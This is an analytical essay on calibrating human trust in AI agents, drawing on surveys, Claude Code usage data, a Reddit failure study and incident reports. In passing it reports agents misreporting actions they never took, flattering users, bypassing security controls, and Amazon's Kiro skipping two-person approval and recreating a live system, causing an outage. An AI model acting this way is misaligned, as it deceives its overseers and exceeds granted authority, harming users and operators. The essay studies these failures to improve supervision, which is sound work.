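Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, and it does not always match their trust. A user may doubt an agent but leave it unsupervised for lack of time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the opposite case, a worker who believes an agent is highly accurate but keeps doing a task themselves because it is personally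 meaningful.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust, and the reliance that follows from it, matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. These can lead to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it.

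Lee and See describe cases of both misuse and disuse of automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. A user misuses a web agent by leaving it unsupervised when its error rate is above the break-even rate. Disuse is watching the agent, or doing the work by hand, when the agent is reliable enough to leave alone.

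Trust can also be too insensitive to differences in capability. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot. It has low functional specificity if the user trusts an agent equally to search for flights and to pay for them, though the agent does one much better than the other. It has low temporal specificity if the user trusts an agent as much as before after an update has made it worse.

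### How researchers measure trust calibration

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw and rated their trust after each one from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 3.10, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. For that task, the students' wish to be asked before the agent acted averaged 4.65. Some regretted delegating even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do.

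Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students calibrated their trust to each task. The students distinguished between tasks, and they were sensibly wary of an email they couldn't recall. But they rated how successful they thought the agent was, which doesn't show whether their trust matched its actual reliability.

Questionnaires can also be poor predictors of behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

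Researchers can observe what people do instead of relying on what they say. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) used an interface in which people could either carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so their choices showed how much they relied on it. But those choices would look the same for a user who delegates everything to a perfect agent and one who delegates everything to a terrible agent.

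To measure calibration, researchers also need the agent's actual success rate for each type of task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) fixed the AI's accuracy on three tasks, so researchers could compare people's beliefs about its accuracy with the actual figures.

An overall average can hide serious mistakes. Suppose a user takes ten one-way flights and ten multi-city trips a year. The agent gets 0.5% of the one-way bookings and 5.5% of the multi-city bookings wrong, but the user believes the reverse. Perhaps the agent once stalled on a one-way booking, while its multi-city errors were silent. With the costs from the earlier flight example, the results per booking are:

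| Trip | Actual error rate | User's estimate | What the user does | Average gain | Best choice | Average gain from best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.5% | 5.5% | Books by hand | $0 | Let the agent work alone | $7 |
| Multi-city | 5.5% | 0.5% | Lets the agent work alone | −$23 | Book by hand | $0 |

The user's average estimate, 3%, is exactly right, but they lose $230 a year when they could have gained $70. Someone who expected a 3% error rate on every trip would book them all by hand and neither gain nor lose money. Both people would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey that asked only about flights in general.

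### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

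The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found that the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

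### Learned skill or complacency

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned when they are needed. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, because users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

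But an interruption only shows that the user noticed something. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. If that share also holds for experienced users, they make about three such interruptions in every 100 turns. They would be catching at most three quarters of the agent's errors if it went wrong in four of those 100 turns, and at most a fifth if it went wrong in 15. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors users missed, so the usage data fit both cases.

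The experienced users may also have been more trusting, or better programmers, when they began. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and people who use a tool that heavily may differ from other new users. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people discovering the setting, because Claude Code asks for approval by default. Anthropic acknowledges that the default may play a part, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

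Anthropic also argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which would be disuse. It cites a test by the evaluator METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weak support, because an agent that fails half the time needs supervision unless its failures do very little harm. Short turns may therefore be a reasonable response to its unreliability. Anthropic's internal use provides stronger evidence. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks there doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

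To tell whether users are skilled or complacent, a company could have experts count the errors left in a random sample of finished sessions. If serious errors were no more common in automatically approved sessions than in closely supervised ones on similar tasks, users would have good reason to let the agent run. Following the same users over time would also show whether individuals changed how they supervise or the more careful users stopped using the agent.

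Even good results for programmers might not apply to shoppers, since software, as Anthropic notes, is unusually easy to test before release.

### What users learn from the failures they notice

People who use an agent for months learn about its reliability mainly from the errors they see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or AI development. They counted cases where an agent departed from what its user expected, but not cases where it lacked the ability to do the task. In the 4,367 posts that described such a failure, they identified 23 kinds, including running on without making progress, ignoring explicit instructions, and reporting actions the agent had never taken.

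They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again afterwards. People tended to rate the more severe kinds as harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). The severe failures they expected to miss included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking.

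Users who notice mild errors more often than severe ones learn from a biased sample. Suppose an agent makes 12 mild errors and 4 severe ones in a year, and its user notices 90% of the mild errors but only 25% of the severe ones. The user will see about 11 mild errors and one severe one, so about 8% of the errors they see will be severe, compared with 25% of the errors the agent made. More experience of the same kind would make the user more confident in the 8% figure without correcting it.

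The 90% and 25% are only illustrations, because participants judged how noticeable failures would be but weren't tested on whether they would notice them. The two ratings may also influence each other, since people may consider a failure serious partly because it is hard to spot. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Still, people can't learn from failures they never discover, so the main risk for learned trust doesn't depend on the exact correlation.

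Users also forget many of the failures they notice. Before reading the scenarios, participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only about half gave a specific example, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had recalled it unprompted. Asking users how often their agent fails is therefore a poor way to measure its reliability.

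In a study by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the failure was manageable. But the researchers recruited frequent users, so their sample would have missed people who gave up on agents after a serious failure.

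Experience also seemed to change which precautions people preferred. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to suggest rewriting its instructions or checking its work by hand. Instructions are quick to change, but restricting permissions is better when a failure would be severe and the user may not notice it, because the agent can't override the restriction.

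### When the agent or its authority changes

Trust in an agent may be justified at first but not a few months later. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents and identified three kinds of failure that develop over time. The agent's behaviour can drift, its authority can spread beyond the original purpose, and the user can come to depend too much on the agent.

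In one case of behavioural drift, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. A manager who checked only its first few sales could have missed the change, because the loss built up over many small decisions.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed the usual requirement for two people to approve a change, then deleted and recreated a live system, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent's authority could also spread at home. A user who has learned to trust an agent with $60 grocery orders might later connect it to an email account and a travel site. The user may trust it just as much with these, even though months of correct grocery orders don't show how well it handles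 either.

The third change is in the user. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On the driver's final trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road. Months without a crash had given the driver evidence about ordinary traffic, but not about a rare obstacle that the system couldn't handle.

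The incident reports can't show how common such drift is, because they cover only failures that became public. They provide especially little evidence about growing reliance on highly autonomous agents, since 49 of the 54 dependency incidents involved less autonomous systems, mostly chatbots that people used for emotional support. The cases are more useful for identifying events that should prompt a user to resume supervision for a while, such as a new permission or a new kind of task.

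### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. Overall, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. The share who wanted it to do the entire task was 25.3% for communication, 21.1% for travel and 10.0% for mental health. People were divided on personal finance, where 17.0% wanted the AI to do the entire task and 18.7% wanted it to do none of it.

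When other factors were equal, people whose trust was one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, also on a five-point scale. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more automation of it. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some participants clearly did, such as one who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, participants explicitly asked to review, approve or override the agent's work in only 8.8% of the written comments. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2%, which doesn't necessarily mean they would check the result.

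Polls differ widely on how many people would let an AI agent buy things without their approval. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would let an agent spend without their final approval. Most (56%) would not let an agent shop for them at all, 24% would insist on approving every purchase, and 10% would allow more than $25. An Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age found that 9% would let an agent shop autonomously and pay. But in a survey by the marketing agency Croud, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), 69% were open to an agent making purchases they had not individually approved.

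The wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone "open to" unapproved purchases could have in mind only a small one, such as a packet of batteries, while YouGov asked people to name an amount. Croud and Accenture also sell services to companies that want to use AI. The YouGov figures are a better guide to what Americans would accept in spring 2026, but they are still answers about a hypothetical agent.

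Regular AI users are much more willing to delegate. In a June YouGov poll, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. Either group could be misjudging how reliable AI is. Someone who refuses to let an agent reorder $30 of groceries may be giving up a real benefit, since a mistake would cost little. A major purchase needs a far more reliable agent, and using a chatbot every day gives people little evidence that an agent can negotiate well.

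In the Accenture survey, 31% of people said that one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable moving towards autonomous agents, provided there were protections such as adjustable permissions and instant override. One success is almost no evidence of reliability, because even an agent that got 95% of orders wrong would have a 5% chance of getting the first one right. The protections are a much better reason to feel comfortable, because they limit the loss if the agent is unreliable.

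### Correcting misplaced trust

Users' trust may not match the agent's reliability even if a company explains the agent's reasoning to them. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations without making the joint human-AI decisions more accurate, particularly when the AI was wrong.

General warnings don't work well either. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study in which people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, despite a warning that the AI makes mistakes. A warning that applies equally to every task gives the user no reason to check one more carefully than another. A specific warning, such as "This agent gets about one in 18 multi-city trips wrong", is more useful because the user then knows which bookings to make by hand.

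A track record for each type of task would provide such figures. In the example with two kinds of trip, telling the user that the agent gets 97% of bookings right would not help, because the user already believes that. Separate figures of 99.5% and 94.5% would help the user make the best choice for each kind of trip. However, people may be slow to revise their early impressions. Pochampally and colleagues cite evidence that people carry expectations about an AI system from one task to the next and update them cautiously.

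Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether reliability test results would calibrate users' trust better than the agent's own statements of confidence, which often fail to identify the tasks it gets wrong. Test results seem the better choice for now, provided that testers look for silent errors and the display shows the test date and agent version. A company should still test how people respond to the display, because a reassuring one can backfire, as the green ticks may have done in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

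Another approach makes people think before they accept the AI's answer. According to research that Wheeler and colleagues cite, this reduces overreliance but makes the system less convenient or satisfying to use. A travel-booking agent could ask the user to re-enter the destination and date before showing the ticket it had chosen. It could then compare these entries with the ticket, which would catch a booking to the wrong Portland even if the user was hardly paying attention. Users would tolerate the extra work for ten flights a year, but not every time the agent set a search filter.

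Involving users in the work can also help match their trust to the agent's reliability, though it takes up some of the time they hoped to save. In a study of 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks like booking flights and making payments, both the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well trust matched performance. Pochampally and colleagues report that participants easily misjudged the agent when its plan seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Reviewing a plan is therefore a poor way to decide whether to trust an agent, unless the user can check the important details.

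Companies also influence trust through the names they choose. In 2019, IIHS asked drivers about five Level 2 systems, all of which need supervision, and told them only the names. Nearly half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. "Auto browse" or "auto mode" might similarly suggest that an agent needs no supervision, although the survey measured beliefs about cars, not how people behave with software. A misleading name could also affect more decisions for an agent than for a car, because the same name covers everything from finding a recipe to paying for a flight, and the agent may be much more reliable at some tasks than others.
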